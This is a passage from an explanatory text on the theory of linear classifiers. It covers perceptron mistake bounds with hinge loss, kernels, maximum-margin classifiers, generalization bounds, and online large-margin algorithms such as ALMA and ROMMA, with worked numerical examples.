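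With R = 1, ρ = 0.1 and L₁ = 9, the first limit is (10 + 3)² = 169 mistakes, compared with 100 if there were no loss. Neither limit is constant any more, because the comparator's loss can keep growing as examples arrive.

### Two proofs

The first bound needs only one change to the proof for separable data.

1. A mistake changes w·u by y(u·x), which is at least ρ(1 − ℓ) by the definition of the hinge loss. After M mistakes, w·u ≥ ρ(M − L₁).
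2. The length of w is at most R√M, as before, because that step never involved the comparator.
3. Since w·u ≤ ‖w‖, it follows that M ≤ (R/ρ)√M + L₁. Solving this quadratic inequality for √M gives √M ≤ R/(2ρ) + √(R²/(4ρ²) + L₁). The right-hand side is at most R/ρ + √L₁, and squaring gives the bound.

The last simplification loosens the bound considerably, from 117 mistakes to 169 in the example above. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, states the bound in a form equivalent to the unsimplified formula.

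The second bound follows from the same inequality. L₁ is a sum of M losses, so by Cauchy–Schwarz it is at most √M·L₂. Substituting this and dividing by √M gives √M ≤ R/ρ + L₂.

Freund and Schapire proved it differently, by turning inseparable data into separable data. They gave each round its own extra coordinate, which is Δ in that round's input and zero in every other input. In round t's new coordinate, the comparator's entry is y_t·ρℓ_t/Δ, just enough to make up its shortfall in that round. The comparator then has a signed score of at least ρ on every example, so it separates the enlarged data.

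The perceptron's predictions stay the same. When the input of round t arrives, w still has a zero in coordinate t, and no later input has anything there. The theorem for separable data therefore limits the mistakes on the original data too. The squared radius is now at most R² + Δ², and the comparator's squared length has grown from 1 to 1 + ρ²L₂²/Δ², which narrows the margin. The result is

M ≤ (R² + Δ²)(1 + ρ²L₂²/Δ²)/ρ².

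Increasing Δ lengthens the inputs but shortens the comparator. Since Δ exists only in the analysis, we can choose the value that minimizes the right-hand side, Δ² = RρL₂, which gives (R/ρ + L₂)².

### Which bound is tighter

Mohri and Rostamizadeh compare the two bounds by comparing L₁ with L₂². If no loss exceeds 1, squaring never increases a loss, so the second bound is at least as tight. This happens when the comparator classifies every example correctly, but some only narrowly. If the comparator puts a few examples far on the wrong side, squaring magnifies their losses and the first bound is better. The table uses R = 1 and ρ = 0.1 and sums the losses over the whole sequence.

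| Examples that fall short of ρ | L₁ | L₂ | (R/ρ + √L₁)² | First bound, unsimplified | (R/ρ + L₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at distance 0.095, correct side | 20 | 1 | 209 | 137 | 121 |
| 36 at distance 0.075, correct side | 9 | 1.5 | 169 | 117 | 132 |
| 9 on the hyperplane | 9 | 3 | 169 | 117 | 169 |
| 1 at distance 0.8, wrong side | 9 | 9 | 169 | 117 | 361 |

If the sums cover only the rounds where the perceptron makes a mistake, the unsimplified first bound is never larger than the second. But those rounds aren't known in advance. If the sums cover all rounds, the second bound can be smaller when a great many examples fall slightly short of the margin.

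### Choosing the target margin

A wider target margin ρ makes R/ρ smaller but leaves more examples short of it. The best target can be much wider than the true margin, so these bounds are useful even for separable data.

Suppose that R = 1 and a comparator classifies every example correctly. Five examples are at distance 0.01 from its hyperplane, and the others are at distance 0.1 or more. With ρ = 0.01, there is no loss and the bound is 10,000 mistakes, which is no guarantee for a sequence of 5,000 rounds. With ρ = 0.1, each of the five close examples has a loss of 0.9, so L₁ is 4.5 and the bound is 146 mistakes.

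As with separable data, the perceptron doesn't need u or ρ to be chosen. Every pair gives a valid limit on the mistakes in the same run, so the smallest limit applies. Orabona explains that the step size doesn't affect the perceptron's mistakes, so the analysis can use whichever step size gives the best bound.

The second bound expands to L₂² + 2(R/ρ)L₂ + R²/ρ², and its middle term grows with the loss. Orabona describes an algorithm called Gaptron whose bound avoids this term. Gaptron takes gradient steps on a loss function and sometimes predicts at random when its score is close to zero. With the squared hinge loss, his theorem limits its expected number of mistakes to L₂² + 2R²/ρ², where L₂ now covers all rounds. The excess over the comparator's loss is therefore a constant. Like the perceptron's bound, this one holds for every u and ρ at once. However, Gaptron's predictions are random,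 and the user needs an upper limit on the input length R in advance to choose a small enough step size.

### What wrong labels cost

Suppose that u separates the correctly labelled data with margin ρ = 0.1 and that R = 1. Flipping the label of an example at distance s from the hyperplane raises its loss from zero to 1 + s/ρ. An adversary would therefore flip the labels of long inputs far from the boundary, where the loss can reach 11.

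One such label raises the unsimplified limit from 100 to 121 mistakes. Ten raise it to 276, and a hundred to 1,485. The average increase per wrong label falls from 21 mistakes towards 11 as the number of wrong labels grows. It approaches 11 because a mistake on a mislabelled input can push w back by R in the direction of u, and each later mistake may recover only ρ, so undoing that one mistake can take ten more. The bound with L₂ is much looser here, allowing 441 mistakes with a single wrong label. A wrong label on an example at distance 0.1, as close to the boundary as the margin allows, has a loss of only 2 and raises the unsimplified limit from 100 to 103.

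The comparator makes only one mistake on each flipped label, but its number of mistakes cannot in general replace its hinge loss in a bound for the perceptron. On the four "exclusive or" points, the perceptron errs in every round, while the best line errs in a quarter of them. This is consistent with the hinge-loss bounds, because every comparator has an average hinge loss of at least 1 on those points.

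Other learners face a computational obstacle too. According to *Online Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2024), an efficient online learner that nearly matched the best linear rule under arbitrary labels would also solve an offline problem known to be intractable. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* uses an intermediate benchmark, which counts one error for each example on which the comparator misses its margin, however far the example is on the wrong side. A flipped label then adds 1 to the benchmark instead of up to 11, but the rest of the bound depends on the dimension and grows with the number of rounds.

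Random label errors are easier to handle than deliberate ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues let an adversary choose inputs of length at most 1 with margin γ, but each label is wrong with probability at most η. Their efficient learner makes ηT + O(T^(3/4)/γ) mistakes in expectation over T rounds. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, its expected error rate against the observed labels is therefore at most 5 percent in the long run. With a margin of 0.1, the perceptron's hinge-loss bound could allow an error rate of 55 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

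All these guarantees take the inputs as given, and hinge-loss bounds can fail when people alter their features in response to the rule.

### Richer features: the kernel perceptron

Data that no line separates may become separable when more features are added. In the "exclusive or" problem, the label is minus the product of the two coordinates, so adding the single feature x₁x₂ makes the data separable. In other problems, we may not know which products matter, and including all of them can be computationally infeasible.

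A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that equals the dot product of two expanded feature vectors, φ(x)·φ(x′), but takes much less computation. For example, (1 + x·x′)² is the dot product of vectors that contain, up to constant factors, every product of at most two coordinates.

The perceptron can use a kernel because its weight vector is just a sum of misclassified inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its score on a new input is therefore

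y₁K(x₁, x) + y₂K(x₂, x) + … + y_M K(x_M, x),

where the sum runs over its past mistakes. The kernel perceptron stores these examples and never writes down a weight vector. Freund and Schapire trace the method to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer.

The mistake bounds still hold because the algorithm is a perceptron running in the expanded space. The squared length of φ(x) is φ(x)·φ(x) = K(x, x), so R² becomes the largest value of K(x, x). The comparator and the margin are also defined in the expanded space.

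With the kernel (1 + x·x′)², each of the four "exclusive or" points has K(x, x) = 9, and the margin is √2. The bound is therefore 9/2, which means at most four mistakes. If the points arrive in the order of the table above, the kernel perceptron makes exactly four mistakes, three in the first pass and one in the second, and none after that.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of features, which can be enormous. Freund and Schapire used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Products of up to four pixels give about 16 billion features, far more than their 60,000 training images. Learners that stay in the middle of the surviving rules have mistake limits of order d·log(R/γ), which would be useless with d = 16 billion features.

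They made repeated passes over the images with the perceptron, using kernels (1 + x·x′)^k. The table shows the total number of mistakes in telling 9s from other digits, averaged over ten random orders of the images.

| Degree k | After 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,085 | 37,408 | not run |
| 2 | 1,668 | 5,694 | 7,715 |
| 4 | 1,240 | 2,323 | 2,367 |
| 5 | 1,229 | 2,132 | 2,150 |

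At degree 1, the perceptron still made about 3,700 mistakes per pass between the fourth and tenth passes. From degree 5 up, the data were separable and mistakes almost stopped. The biggest improvement came between degrees 1 and 2, before the data were separable. This fits the hinge-loss bounds, in which an example that falls slightly short of the margin adds little to the bound. Fewer mistakes also meant less computation, because every stored mistake adds a term to each score. For all ten digits, ten passes took about six days at degree 1, while thirty passes took about eight hours at degree 5 or 6.

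Adding features doesn't help if it makes the data separable only by a tiny margin. Adding features also lengthens the inputs. If ‖x‖ = 1, the polynomial kernel of degree k gives K(x, x) = 2^k, so the margin must also grow for the bound to improve. An extreme case is the kernel that equals 1 when its inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. It gives each input its own feature, so any n distinct inputs are orthogonal, like the adversary's inputs in the lower bound for separable data. They are separable whatever their labels, but only with a margin of 1/√n, and the perceptron makes all n mistakes that the bound allows.

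## Why is the maximum-margin classifier the natural target?

The perceptron's mistake bound depends on the widest margin that any separator achieves, but the perceptron may never find that separator. It stops changing once it stops making mistakes, and its boundary may then pass very close to an example. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that the perceptron guarantees only "some" separating plane. The maximum-margin classifier gives the smallest mistake bound, and its predictions on the training inputs stay the same under larger shifts in those inputs than any other separator's would. Its advantage on new data is less clear, because the perceptron's final rule has an error guarantee of the same order.

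### A correct rule with almost no margin

Let A = (1, 3) have label +1 and B = (−1, 0.3) have label −1, and suppose A arrives first. The first score is zero, which counts as a mistake, so the perceptron adds A to its weights, giving w = (1, 3). A now has a score of 10 and B has a score of −0.1. Both predictions are right, so the perceptron never changes again, however often A and B return.

B is only 0.1/√10, or about 0.032, from the perceptron's final boundary. The rule (1, 0) puts both points at distance 1, the largest margin possible for a rule through the origin, so the perceptron has stopped with about a thirtieth of the best margin.

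### The widest strip

The maximum-margin classifier is the unit vector v that makes the smallest value of y_t(v·x_t) as large as possible. There is a more convenient form. Any separator w can be scaled, without moving its hyperplane, until its nearest example has a signed score of exactly 1. That example is then at distance 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest such vector. The problem becomes:

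minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_t(w·x_t) ≥ 1 for every example.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents the maximum-margin classifier as the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), where "hard" means that no example may fall short of the margin. The solution is unique. If two different unit vectors both achieved the best margin, their average would give every example a signed score of at least that margin. But the average would be shorter than 1, so rescaling it to length 1 would give a margin larger than the best.

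Only the nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the answer. The solution has the form

w = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + … + α_n y_n x_n,

where no α is negative and every example farther away than γ has α = 0. Deleting such an example leaves the classifier unchanged. The perceptron's weights have the same form, except that its coefficients count mistakes. In the example, (1, 0) equals A/11 − 10B/11, so to point in that direction the perceptron would have to err on B exactly ten times as often as on A. That takes at least 11 mistakes, and the bound R²/γ² allows only 10. The perceptron therefore cannot stop at the maximum-margin classifier here, in whatever order A and B arrive.

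The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. In the plane, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. If the rule may have an offset, the maximum-margin hyperplane bisects the shortest segment between the two classes' hulls at a right angle, as *A Comparison of the Triangle Algorithm and SMO* (2016) describes, so the margin is half the distance between the hulls. A and B are 3.36 apart, so their margin with an offset is 1.68.

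The same picture works without an offset if we add each example's mirror image with the opposite label, because a rule through the origin always gives x and −x opposite labels. The positive class then consists of A and −B = (1, −0.3), and the point of its hull closest to the origin is (1, 0). The negative hull is the reflection of the positive one, so its closest point is (−1, 0). The hulls are 2 apart, and the margin is half that distance, or 1.

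### The smallest mistake bound

The bound on the number of mistakes, R²/γ², is smallest when the comparator has the widest margin γ. For A and B, the bound is 10 mistakes with (1, 0) as the comparator and 10,000 with (1, 3).

The perceptron gets the smaller limit without finding the maximum-margin classifier, and predicting with that classifier wouldn't lower the limit further. A learner could recompute the maximum-margin classifier after every round, using all the examples so far. An inequality in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) implies that each mistake raises the squared length of this learner's weight vector by at least 1/R². The squared length equals 1 divided by the squared margin on the examples so far, so it never exceeds 1/γ². The learner therefore makes at most R²/γ² mistakes, the same limit as the perceptron's.

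### From mistakes to accuracy on new data

If the training examples and all future examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and every example has length at most R and margin at least γ under some fixed rule, then a mistake bound yields a bound on the error rate. The technique for deriving it is called online-to-batch conversion, and its simplest version takes three steps.

1. The rule that the perceptron holds before a given round depends only on earlier examples. The next example is therefore a fair test of that rule, and the chance of a mistake in that round is the rule's expected error rate on new data.
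2. Over n + 1 rounds, these chances add up to the expected number of mistakes, which is at most R²/γ².
3. The n + 1 rules therefore have an average error rate of at most R²/(γ²(n + 1)). A learner that runs the perceptron once through n training examples, saves every rule and picks one of the n + 1 at random has at most that expected error rate.

If the margin is a tenth of the radius, 10,000 training examples bring the error rate below 1 percent. Freund and Schapire replace the random choice with a vote in which each rule's weight is the number of rounds it survived. Voting may work much better than a random choice, but the upper bound on its error rate is twice as high, at 2 percent.

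These figures are averages over all possible training sets. Mohri and Rostamizadeh quote a conversion that holds with probability 1 − δ and selects a single rule by its record in later rounds. It adds 6√(ln(2(n + 1)/δ)/n) to the fraction of mistakes. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5 percent, this adds 22 percentage points to the original 1 percent.

Better analysis has removed most of this cost, even for the ordinary final rule. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, let the perceptron cycle through a separable training set until it completes a pass without a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of its last rule is at most of order

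R²/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n.

The same bound holds for the maximum-margin classifier, and the proof settled a question open since 1974. No learner can improve on the order of this bound when the dimension is high. In both cases, γ is the best margin that the training set allows, so a rule such as (1, 3), which has almost no margin, gets the same guarantee as long as a much better rule exists.

Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson, in *From Margin To Sparsity*, explain why it is enough for a large-margin classifier to exist. The perceptron's final rule depends only on the examples it got wrong during training, and there are at most R²/γ² of these. It classifies all the others correctly although they never changed its weights, so they serve as a test set. The proof only has to account for the number of ways to choose a small subset of the training data. The maximum-margin classifier may depend on far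 more examples. If the positive examples lie on one line and the negative ones on a parallel line, every example can be a support vector, whereas the perceptron may need only two.

### Bounds that depend on the margin a rule achieves

Another kind of guarantee covers every linear rule at once, no matter how a learner found it. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove the sharpest one. The n training examples must be independent draws from one distribution, which can be any distribution over inputs of length at most R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule through the origin that classifies the whole training set with a margin of at least γ, where γ is at least R/√n, has an error rate of at most

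c·[ (R²/(γ²n))·ln(eγ²n/R²) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

The constant c is the same for all distributions and dimensions. The first bound of this kind, by Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor in 1999, had ln² n in place of the first logarithm. If some training examples fall short of the margin, Larsen and Schalburg's bound adds the fraction that do, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. A matching lower bound shows that only the constant can be improved. Since the theorem doesn't give c a value, it describes how the error scales but can't give a numerical guarantee for a particular classifier.

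The proof builds on an earlier argument for why a bound can depend on the margin instead of the dimension. A random projection maps the inputs and the weight vector into k dimensions, and the weight vector is then rounded to a point on a grid. If k is somewhat larger than R²/γ², nearly every score changes by less than half the margin, so nearly every prediction stays the same. The number of grid points grows exponentially with k but doesn't depend on the original dimension. The infinitely many linear rules therefore reduce to a finite list, and if that list is short enough, it is unlikely that any rule on it does well on the training set by luck alone.

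Here γ is the margin that the rule itself achieves, so these bounds are strongest for the maximum-margin classifier. For A and B, R²/γ² is 10 under (1, 0) and 10,000 under (1, 3), so the second rule needs a thousand times as many examples for the same leading term. But a weaker guarantee doesn't imply more errors. Graepel and colleagues list results for perceptrons and SVMs with the same degree-4 kernel, each trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Averaged over the ten digits, the test error was 0.42 percent for the perceptron and 0.38 percent for the SVM. The SVM had the lower error on five digits, the perceptron on one, and they tied on four. The advantage of the wider margin was far smaller than the bounds for attained margins might suggest.

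### Distance to a label flip

The third argument for a wide margin requires neither a distribution nor an unknown constant. If an input x moves by a vector z, its score changes by w·z, which is at most ‖w‖·‖z‖ in absolute value. To reach the boundary, x must therefore move at least |w·x|/‖w‖, which is its distance from the hyperplane. Moving x this far straight towards the hyperplane brings it to the boundary, and moving it any further in that direction flips its predicted label.

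Under the perceptron's rule (1, 3), B reaches the boundary by moving from (−1, 0.3) to (−0.99, 0.33). Under (1, 0), it has to move much farther, to (0, 0.3). The maximum-margin classifier is the separator that makes the shortest move from any training example to the boundary as long as possible. Resistance to such moves is the strongest of the three arguments for using this classifier, because it depends directly on the margin of the chosen rule. However, the argument covers only the training inputs, and a new input can lie much closer to the boundary. The distance to the boundary also matters when an adversary alters inputs, and when people change their features to win a favourable decision.

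### One outlier can set the boundary

Since only the nearest examples count, a single bad one can change the classifier greatly. Suppose we add a third example, C = (−1, 0.4), with label +1. It lies right next to B and may be a labelling error, but the data are still separable, so the hard-margin rule has to separate B from C. The margin drops from 1 to 0.047. The best direction turns by 71 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.7, 2), which is almost the same direction as the perceptron's rule (1, 3). The bound R²/γ² rises from 10 to about 4,490.

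The perceptron's mistakes may rise much less. If C arrives only once, the comparator (1, 0) with a target margin of 1 has a total hinge loss of 2, and the unsimplified hinge-loss bound gives at most 13 mistakes.

The usual remedy is the soft-margin SVM, which lets examples fall short of the margin but penalises the shortfall. It minimises ‖w‖² + λ(ξ₁ + … + ξ_n), where ξ_t is the amount by which the signed score of example t falls short of 1. With C included, the hard-margin solution has ‖w‖² = 449. The vector (1, 0) has ‖w‖² = 1 and a shortfall of 2, so it is the better of the two when λ is below 224. Geometrically, a soft margin limits the weight of any one example, which shrinks the two hulls. *Optimization Over Zonotopes and Training Support Vector Machines* calls them "reduced" convex hulls. An isolated point can then no longer fix the boundary alone, but the user has to choose λ.

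### Units and norms

The maximum-margin classifier also depends on how the features are measured. With an offset, the maximum-margin hyperplane for A and B is perpendicular to the segment between them, and it assigns the new input (0.5, 0) to the negative class. If we record the second feature in units ten times as large, A becomes (1, 0.3) and B becomes (−1, 0.03), and the same procedure assigns (0.5, 0) to the positive class. The data contain the same information and the same linear rules are available, but a different rule now has the widest margin.

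Stretching an input doesn't change how a rule through the origin classifies it, but a single long input can inflate R. Graepel and colleagues therefore suggest dividing every input by its length, and prove that this never increases the mistake bound. For A and B, this rescaling lowers the bound from 10 to 1.94, so the learner makes at most one mistake, and turns the maximum-margin classifier by 27 degrees.

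The maximum-margin classifier depends on how distance is measured, and using Euclidean distance does not always give the safest classifier. Suppose the only training input is (2, 1) with label +1, and an adversary may change both features by the same amount. The Euclidean maximum-margin direction is (2, 1), and the input reaches its boundary when each feature drops by 5/3. Under the direction (1, 0), each feature has to drop by 2, so that classifier is safer against this adversary. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes Euclidean geometry or its extension to infinitely many dimensions, which kernels use.

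### Good predictions without a wide margin, and the reverse

When there are few dimensions, a linear classifier can generalize without a wide margin. Linear rules with an offset in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, which by itself limits how far training error and true error can differ. For lines in the plane and 100,000 independent examples, the bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the true error at most 5.7 percentage points above the training error with 95 percent probability, whatever the margin. For the maximum-margin classifier, *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) gives an error bound of order d/n for n examples, which doesn't depend on the margin either.

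A wide margin also doesn't guarantee good predictions if new data differ from the training data. Suppose every training input is (1, 2) with label +1 or (−1, −2) with label −1. The first feature reflects the real cause of the label, and the second is a shortcut, such as a background that happens to match the class in every training photograph. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), and its margin equals the radius, which is the largest margin possible. If the shortcut reverses, a positive input becomes (1, −2) and gets a score of −3. Every prediction is then wrong, although the rule (1, 0), with less than half the margin, would always be right. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves that the maximum-margin classifier can fall to zero accuracy in this way. The margin bounds don't apply because the new inputs don't come from the training distribution.

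Noisy labels cause a different problem, even when the distribution stays the same. When there are more features than examples, some linear rule usually separates the training data, even if some labels are wrong. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss, then gradually turns towards the maximum-margin classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this tendency "an important clue, not a complete explanation" of why such learners do well on new data. In some cases it would be better to stop training before it reaches the maximum-margin classifier.

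In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) used gradient descent to train a classifier on 972 examples from two overlapping clouds in 3,888 dimensions, with each label flipped with probability 10 percent. The error on new data first fell, then rose as the classifier came closer to fitting every training label. They also prove that if the number of dimensions grows like n·log n, where n is the number of examples, every rule that separates the training data has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at least the order of 1/log n. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of examples. With suitable early stopping, the excess falls much faster, for instance like (log n)/n when the clouds' spread shrinks exponentially from one direction to the next. The result shows that a good stopping time exists but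 doesn't give a practical way to find it, because it depends on the unknown best rule.

None of this contradicts the margin bounds. When 10 percent of labels are flipped at random, no rule can predict them with an error rate below 10 percent. Online-to-batch conversion therefore implies that R²/γ² is on average at least about a tenth of n, so even the maximum-margin classifier has a narrow margin on such data. The lower bound also applies to a perceptron that runs until it fits every label, so the problem comes from separating noisy data, whichever separator is used.

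Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a similar gap for labels that follow a logistic model. In a broad class of problems, any rule that separates the training data needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. They note that this is compatible with earlier results in which the maximum-margin classifier fits noisy labels and still predicts well, since those results rely on particular assumptions about the data. They conjecture that the maximum-margin classifier's excess error stays above a positive constant rather than falling slowly, especially when the variance of the data is concentrated in a few directions.

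## Which online learners reach a large margin, and at what cost?

A perceptron can reach a large margin if it also updates on examples it classifies correctly but only narrowly. With a suitable threshold, it guarantees a third of the best margin with at most three times as many updates, and the bound on its mistakes hardly rises. Some learners guarantee 90 percent or more of the best margin, but they need many more updates, advance knowledge of the margin, or more computation. Although the logistic loss has no explicit margin term, gradient descent on it also approaches the maximum-margin classifier, but very slowly.

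### Updating on narrow successes

The smallest change to the perceptron is to replace its test for a mistake, y(w·x) ≤ 0, with y(w·x) ≤ β for a fixed β > 0. The learner then updates after every mistake and also after any correct prediction whose signed score is β or less.

In *On the Perceptron's Compression*, Moran, Nachum and colleagues (2018) prove a guarantee for this learner, which they credit to Krauth and Mézard (1987) and to Collobert and Bengio (2004). R, γ and the comparator v have the same meanings as in the perceptron's theorem.

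1. Every update raises w·v by at least γ, whether or not the prediction was wrong. After U updates, w·v ≥ Uγ.
2. Every update raises ‖w‖² by 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖², which is now at most 2β + R². After U updates, ‖w‖² ≤ U(R² + 2β).
3. Since w·v ≤ ‖w‖, there are at most (R² + 2β)/γ² updates. Putting this number into step 2 shows that ‖w‖ never exceeds (R² + 2β)/γ.
4. If the learner cycles through a finite training set until it needs no more updates, every signed score exceeds β. Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that the final margin exceeds βγ/(R² + 2β).

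The bound on mistakes is smaller than the bound on updates. An update after a mistake adds at most R² to ‖w‖², while any other update adds at most R² + 2β. If M of the U updates follow mistakes, then U²γ² ≤ UR² + 2β(U − M). Solving for M and maximizing over U gives at most (R² + 2β)²/(8βγ²) mistakes if β is at least R²/2, and at most R²/γ² if β is smaller. The table gives both bounds as multiples of R²/γ².

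| Threshold β | Guaranteed share of the best margin | Updates, at most | Mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| R²/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| R² | 1/3 | 3 | 1.125 |
| 10R² | 10/21 | 21 | 5.5 |

The learner is therefore guaranteed to reach a quarter of the best margin without increasing the mistake bound. As β grows, the guaranteed share approaches one half but never reaches it.

The outcome can be much better than the guarantee. On A = (1, 3) with label +1 and B = (−1, 0.3) with label −1, the plain perceptron stops after one mistake with about a thirtieth of the best margin. Now suppose the learner uses the threshold β = R² = 10 and A and B alternate. After the first update, w = (1, 3) and B has a signed score of 0.1, which is correct but below the threshold. The learner subtracts B ten times, while A's score stays above 10, and stops at w = (11, 0) after 11 updates but only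 one mistake. This is exactly the maximum-margin direction, where the plain perceptron can never stop.

Unlike in the plain perceptron, the step size matters here. Making the steps ten times as long has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A sensible β also depends on R, which the learner may not know in advance. Moran and colleagues therefore reset β to 4‖x‖² whenever the learner updates on an input x whose squared length exceeds the current β. This version guarantees a third of the best margin with at most 10R²/γ² updates.

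To get past half of the best margin, they let the threshold grow with the number of updates t, roughly like t^(a−1) for a chosen a between 1 and 2. For inputs of length at most 1, the final margin is about a/2 of the best, after at most (1/γ)^(2/(2−a)) updates. Reaching 90 percent of the best margin takes a = 1.8, which raises the limit to γ^(−10) updates, or 10 billion when γ = 0.1. Moran and colleagues describe pairs of points on which the learner needs on the order of this many updates, so the limit isn't just a product of loose analysis.

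### Aiming for a fraction of the best margin

A more direct approach tests the distance instead of the score. Let s be the shortfall the user will accept, so that s = 0.1 means 90 percent of the best margin. The learner updates whenever y(w·x)/‖w‖ ≤ (1 − s)γ. Panagiotakopoulos and Tsampouka (2011), in *The Perceptron with Dynamic Margin*, prove a bound for this rule of order R²/(sγ²), up to a logarithmic factor. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the bound is about 4,200 updates. However, the user has to know γ fairly well, because if the target distance is greater than γ, no rule can meet it and the updates never end.

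The perceptron's weights give an upper bound that can be used in place of γ. After t updates, w·v ≥ tγ, so ‖w‖/t is at least γ. In the example with A and B, the final weights after 11 updates are (11, 0), so ‖w‖/t = 1. The margin achieved is also 1, so no separator through the origin has a larger margin.

Panagiotakopoulos and Tsampouka's learner uses ‖w‖/t in place of γ while it runs. Its worst-case bound is about 180 billion updates for the same numbers, but it needed far fewer in experiments. With s = 0.01 on a collection of 804,414 news articles, it finished in 311 seconds. ROMMA, another online learner, took 298,159 seconds, or about three and a half days. A specialised SVM solver, which can revisit stored examples more selectively, took only 52 seconds.

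Gentile's ALMA (approximate large margin algorithm) achieves any chosen fraction of the best margin without knowing γ, and its worst-case bound is much smaller. In its Euclidean version, ALMA divides every input by its length, so R = 1 and γ is the margin of the rescaled data. It also never lets w grow longer than 1. If k − 1 updates have taken place so far, it proceeds as follows:

- It updates if y(w·x) ≤ (1 − s)·√8/(s√k).
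- The update adds (√2/√k)·yx to w.
- If w is then longer than 1, ALMA shrinks it back to length 1.

The test starts out impossibly strict and relaxes as k grows. With s = 0.1, the required score is at least 1 until ALMA has made 648 updates, and no score can exceed 1, so ALMA updates in each of its first 648 rounds, right or wrong. Gentile proves that the number √8/(s√k), which acts as ALMA's estimate of the margin, never falls below γ during the run. Any example that passes the test is therefore at a distance greater than (1 − s)γ. The number of updates is at most

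(2/γ²)·(2/s − 1)² + 8/s − 4.

Halving a small shortfall from the best margin thus roughly quadruples the limit on updates. With γ = 0.1, the limit is 1,812 updates for half the best margin, 72,276 for 90 percent of it and about 7.9 million for 99 percent.

A learner can reach a larger margin than its worst-case guarantee. *The Role of Weight Shrinking in Large Margin Perceptron Learning* (2012) studies a perceptron that shrinks its old weights as it learns. In most cases, settings that guarantee only 85 to 90 percent of the best margin were enough to reach 99 percent of it.

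### Compressing the past into one constraint

A learner that wants the whole margin can re-solve the maximum-margin problem as examples arrive, but the list of constraints grows with the data. Li and Long, in *The Relaxed Online Maximum Margin Algorithm*, replace the list with a single constraint. Their learner, ROMMA, starts with the shortest vector that gives the first example a signed score of 1. After each later mistake, it chooses the shortest new vector w′ that satisfies

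w′·w ≥ ‖w‖²  and  y(w′·x) ≥ 1.

The first condition stands in for everything learned so far. It describes the half-space whose closest point to the origin is the current w, and every vector that meets all the past constraints lies in it. The second condition deals with the new example. The solution takes about as much work to compute as a perceptron update:

w′ = [(‖x‖²‖w‖² − y(w·x))·w + ‖w‖²(y − w·x)·x] / [‖x‖²‖w‖² − (w·x)²].

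The proof of ROMMA's mistake bound uses the length of w. The vector v/γ satisfies every constraint, so ‖w‖ never exceeds 1/γ. At each mistake, w is at least 1/R away from satisfying the new constraint, and ROMMA's update is perpendicular to w, so ‖w‖² grows by at least 1/R². ROMMA therefore makes at most R²/γ² mistakes, the same bound as the perceptron's. Li and Long's argument also applies to the learner that solves the full problem each round.

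Basic ROMMA, like the perceptron, stops updating once it makes no more mistakes, so it may end with a tiny margin. Aggressive ROMMA updates whenever the signed score is below 1. Its weight vector has length at most 1/γ, so an example with a score of at least 1 − s is at least (1 − s)γ from the separating hyperplane. The score is below 1 − s in at most R²/(s²γ²) rounds. For 90 percent of the best margin (s = 0.1) and γ = R/10, that is 10,000 rounds. This doesn't bound the number of updates, because the score may be slightly below 1 in infinitely many rounds. In the journal version, Li and Long (2002) show that a batch algorithm based on aggressive ROMMA converges to the maximum-margin classifier without an offset.

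On A and B, aggressive ROMMA needs two updates. The first gives (0.1, 0.3), and the second gives (1, 0), the exact answer. The algorithm replaces the constraints from past examples with a single constraint, which loses no information when there are only two examples.

Li and Long ran the learners on 60,000 handwritten digits with the degree-4 polynomial kernel. In one pass, the ten classifiers, one per digit, made a total of 7,970 mistakes with the perceptron, 7,963 with ROMMA and 6,077 with aggressive ROMMA. The test errors were 2.84, 2.48 and 2.14 percent, respectively. After four passes they were much closer, at 1.85, 1.77 and 1.67 percent.

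### Moving no farther than necessary

Passive-aggressive learners choose the new weights closest to the current ones, where ROMMA chooses the shortest. Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, require a signed score of at least 1 on the latest example. If the score already meets this, the learner does nothing. Otherwise the shortfall is the hinge loss ℓ = 1 − y(w·x), and the learner replaces w with

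w + (ℓ/‖x‖²)·yx,

which brings the score to exactly 1. Whereas the perceptron always adds the whole input, this learner adjusts the step to the size of the error.

If the data are separable with margin γ, the sum of the squared losses is at most R²/γ². Each mistake has a loss of at least 1, so there are again at most R²/γ² mistakes. Similarly, at most R²/(s²γ²) rounds have a loss above s. As with aggressive ROMMA, the number of updates has no such limit.

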